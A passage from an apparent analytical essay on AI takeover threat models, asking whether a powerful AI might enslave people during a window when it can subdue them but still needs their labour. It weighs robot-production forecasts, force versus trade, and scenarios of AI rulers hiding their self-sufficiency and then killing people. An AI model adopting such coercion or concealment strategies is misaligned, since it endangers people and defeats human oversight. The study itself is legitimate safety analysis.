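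Colonial governments in Africa used a milder form of this method by imposing taxes payable only in cash, which pushed many people into working for settlers and mines. Whether such work counts as forced labour depends on whether hunger is a penalty the master imposes or just the lack of a better offer. If the master took the land to make people work, hunger looks much more like a penalty.

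## Whether an AI could rule people and still need their work

An AI powerful enough to own all the land might have no use for human workers. Enslavement therefore depends on timing as well as cost, because the AI must be strong enough to subdue people while it still gains from their labour.

### The Goldilocks zone

Bales calls this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. An AI below the zone cannot subdue people. An AI above it could do their work better itself and would have little to fear from them, so it would have neither practical reason to rule them.

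There would be a period in which AI could rule people and still need their work only if it became able to control them before it stopped needing them. As a hypothetical example, if AI could subdue people from 2035 and needed their work until 2045, that period would last ten years. If the two dates were swapped, there would be no such period.

Gradual progress would take AI through a zone where it could rule people and still need their work only if such a zone exists. AI will probably improve in small steps, but that doesn't show that the zone exists. AI might stop needing people's work before it could rule them, just as a growing child might become too big to fit in a cupboard before being able to reach the shelf above it.

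Bales also considers the opposite view, that any system able to control people would be too capable to need them. The argument is most convincing for an AI that rules with robots. A machine that can chase someone through a building and hold them down can probably also carry boxes and lay bricks, so an AI with enough robot guards would have much of the workforce it needed. The argument is less convincing for drones, since an armed drone can threaten a technician but cannot change a pump. An AI that ruled through human helpers, or by controlling the electricity supply, might not need robots to control people.

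Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no more capable than people could overpower them by outnumbering them, having more resources and acting together. If so, AI could become able to rule people well before it reached superintelligence, when it would be more likely to need human workers.

If there were many AI systems of different abilities, some would probably be in the zone at any given time. Bales points out that this might make no difference to people, because the most capable systems might decide what happened to them, or the systems in the zone might use other AI for labour.

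### Planning ability without hands

The best reason to expect a Goldilocks zone is that AI improves faster at some tasks than at others. Bales mentions that a system could have the abilities it needs to seize power but be weak enough in other areas to still benefit from human work. Today's AI is uneven in roughly this way. It can settle old questions in mathematics, but the AI that ran the café in Stockholm had to hire people to make the coffee.

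In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee describe a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces so that it can tell them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes that people would not put up with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also expects AI to design things and manage the people who build them before general-purpose robots take over the building work. An AI could set up such an arrangement without force, by hiring people, and it would become slavery only if they could not leave.

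The workers' position would depend on what the AI needed from them. If it needed only manual labor, almost any healthy adult could do the work, and it could easily replace someone who refused. If it also needed knowledge it lacked, it would depend on the particular people who had that knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about specific machines that nobody has written down. An AI would find it hard to force such people to work well, because it could not easily tell what they were withholding. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

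An AI that was brilliant at engineering would also be well placed to end its dependence on human labor. Cotra thinks it might bypass ordinary robots by directing laboratory research into tiny machines that copy themselves, but Lee thinks such a technology could take decades to develop. Uneven ability makes a Goldilocks zone likely, but the zone might not last long.

### What robots can do in late 2026

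Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). IDC, another market research firm, counted about 18,500 in all of 2025. Most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops.

Few of these machines replace workers. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports IDC's estimate that about 70% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. The other 30%, roughly 7,500 robots, went into real-world work.

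That work is narrow. A robot called Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia, which is a small volume for a large distribution centre. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months before their maker retired them. Tesla began building its Optimus robot on a production line this autumn but doesn't expect to start selling it to other companies until around the end of 2027. The research firm Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in full production use in factories or supply chains through 2028.

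Cotra and Lee disagree about what limits the robots most. Lee emphasizes their hardware. A human hand can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and it heals when cut, whereas a robot may need repairs after a few days. Cotra thinks inadequate software is the bigger problem. If she is right, a better AI could make existing robots much more useful, and the AI's dependence on people might shrink faster than we would expect from sales figures.

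For now, AI systems depend heavily on human work. In January 2026, Cotra described in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, what they would have to do if everyone died. Just to keep running, they would have to maintain power stations, the grid and data centres. To make more copies of themselves, they would eventually have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

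Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. Lee does not dispute this, but nobody seems to have counted. He points out that many of these people have to be in particular places, such as at a mine in Chile, up a telephone pole or in a narrow space where a cable needs connecting. Even if a robot does 99% of such a job, a person must be there for the rest. Workers scattered across mines and substations are much harder for an AI master to guard than prisoners in a single camp.

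### How long AI might need people

Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep itself running and growing without people. She thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance that it happens within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

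Lee bases his view on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the conversation, he saw small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Self-driving cars handled 99% of situations correctly long before they were reliable enough to carry passengers without a human driver. These are good reasons to distrust a forecast based on prototypes. But people did the engineering in both cases, and Cotra expects much more capable AI to do it in future. Lee also says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. The number has risen rapidly in 2026, though mostly for uses that provide little evidence about whether robots can replace workers.

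Even robots that could do most manual work would take time to build. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) examine what would happen if demand suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

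If AI needed 30 million workers and one robot could replace each of them, building enough robots would take three years at 10 million a year, or 20 years at 1.5 million. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion. They mostly leave out robots helping to build other robots, which would eventually speed up production.

Money could shorten or lengthen the period. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock pays for itself in six weeks if it replaces labour costing $30 an hour. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) warns that rapid automation can undermine its own funding by reducing workers' incomes, and therefore the savings that pay for new machines, until machines earn enough to finance their own expansion.

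A master would be in less of a hurry to replace captives with robots. If three captives covered the same 24 hours as the robot and each cost $15 a day to feed and guard, the robot would take nearly two years to pay for itself instead of six weeks. Forced labour could therefore prolong the dependence on human work that made it useful, unless the AI had other reasons to want robots, such as fear of its workers.

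The dependence would also end in stages. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates three milestones for any sector of the economy:

- **Adequacy:** machines can just barely keep production going without people.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people were gone, because they are no longer worth the trouble of dealing with them or the cost of their food.

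Before machines reach adequacy in the industries that keep AI running, a general strike could eventually shut the AI down. Between adequacy and supremacy, the AI could survive a strike but would still produce more with people than without them, so this is probably when it would be most tempted to enslave them.

The number of people the AI needed would probably keep falling. Cotra notes that once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover. Lee doubts the number could fall that low while robots still needed any human help. If Cotra is right, enslavement would become easier over time but involve a shrinking share of humanity.

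### Force or trade

Even an AI in the Goldilocks zone might prefer to pay people rather than force them to work. Bales compares it to a country that wants what another country's workers produce. War is expensive even for the winner, and the attacker may lose, so trade is often the better choice even for a purely selfish country. An AI that used force would run a similar risk, since people could ally with its rivals or fight back with their own AI systems. Even if those systems were less capable than the attacker, they would reduce its advantage.

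Whether force beats trade depends on the size of this risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI gains 40 a year by paying its workers and 80 by forcing them, but gets nothing if people shut it down in response. If the chance of a shutdown is 30%, force yields 56 on average, which is still more than trade. Above 50%, trade yields more. The risk also continues for as long as the slavery lasts. If the chance of a successful revolt or rescue is 10% a year, the chance of the slavery lasting ten years is only about 35%.

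Using force would probably be riskiest for the AI when it most needed workers. As it grew stronger, it could use force more safely, but human labour would also become less valuable to it. Bales asks whether, for this reason, the abilities of an AI that could rule people and still needed their work would favour trade. Bales leaves the question open, since force can sometimes be the best way to get useful work out of a weaker group.

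Van Belle is more confident, calling slavery "a sub-optimal way to extract physical or mental labour". One of his reasons is that robots are cheaper, better and more reliable at physical work. That may be true of the distant superintelligence he has in mind, but it assumes that the Goldilocks zone is over. His other reason, that an AI has subtler ways to get what it wants from people, also applies within the zone. But his examples include brainwashing and "re-education", which are not clearly alternatives to slavery, since judges in the Foča case listed psychological control among its signs.

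The argument for trade faces several objections. Trade leaves people free to stop trading, so it may not satisfy an AI that expects them to switch it off. An AI that had escaped from its developers might be unable to trade openly, because the authorities could seize its money and prosecute anyone who dealt with it. Rival AIs might agree to divide people among themselves instead of competing for their help.

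Trade can also be a source of power. Bales cites critics who argue that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund give rich countries power over poor ones, and that China's Belt and Road programme of foreign loans and construction does the same for China. An AI that was a region's only lender and employer could have similar power over the people there without threatening anyone.

Trade with some people may not protect others from enslavement. In the 1440s, Portuguese crews raided the West African coast for slaves. Local forces fought back and killed several raiders, including the captain Nuno Tristão. Portugal then turned to trading with African rulers, which broadly fits Bales's argument, but its purchases included slaves. An AI deterred from attacking a well-armed government might likewise pay that government to supply forced workers.

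### When the work runs out

Once machines did everything better than people, an AI would have no economic reason to keep slaves. It could release them, neglect them, look after them or kill them.

Bales suggests that an AI with limited goals might leave people alone once they had nothing to offer it and posed no threat. But being released would not help people much if they could not support themselves. After the American Civil War, most freed slaves received no land, and many worked for landowners as sharecroppers. Those landowners still needed their labor, whereas the AI would not need anyone's. If it released people but kept the farmland and the power stations, many of them might starve.

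Roman masters faced a small version of this choice when slaves fell ill. Some left them on an island in the Tiber to avoid the cost of treating them. According to the historian Suetonius, the emperor Claudius ruled that slaves abandoned there were free, and that a master who killed a sick slave instead was guilty of murder. The slaves gained some protection because the emperor had authority over their masters, but people under an all-powerful AI would have no higher authority to protect them.

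*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how neglect could kill almost everyone without anyone intending it. In one scenario, robots become the main producers and consumers, and solar panels and other infrastructure for machines become more profitable than farms. People can no longer compete for food, and most starve.

Another of their scenarios comes closer to the Goldilocks zone. Two AI systems take control of the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of people accept the two systems as their government and, with their help, win a war against everyone else. The survivors lead pleasant lives, and many fall in love with AI systems whose job is to keep them calm. Meanwhile, the two rulers secretly build enough robots to run the economy. Once the rulers no longer need people, they harvest them and the rest of the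 living world for fuel and building materials.

Critch and Tsimerman wrote these stories to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone, and do not present them as inevitable. The second story is a plausible account of why an AI might treat people well while it needed them. It is a poor example of slavery, because the rulers control people and need their work but keep the peace with entertainment and affection. The killing at the end does not depend on slavery either. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI kills everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

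Van Belle is more hopeful about upkeep. He thinks keeping people happy would take almost none of a sufficiently advanced AI's resources, and that it might set aside parts of the Earth as a park or a zoo. He also sees no obvious reason for a sane AI to kill people who are no threat to it, because it could get energy and materials elsewhere, probably in space. But farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, so feeding everyone would take more than a trivial share of the resources of an AI that was still confined to Earth. Even if upkeep took almost no resources, the AI would need some reason to provide it, such as the wish to protect or preserve people.

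Workers who expected the AI to kill or abandon them would have good reason to resist while it still needed them, particularly if it ordered them to build their robot replacements. The AI could promise to look after them, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once their work had no value. It would therefore have a reason to hide how close it was to managing without them, as the rulers do in Critch and Tsimerman's story. People would have the best chance of securing a guarantee early on, while they could still shut the AI down by refusing to work.
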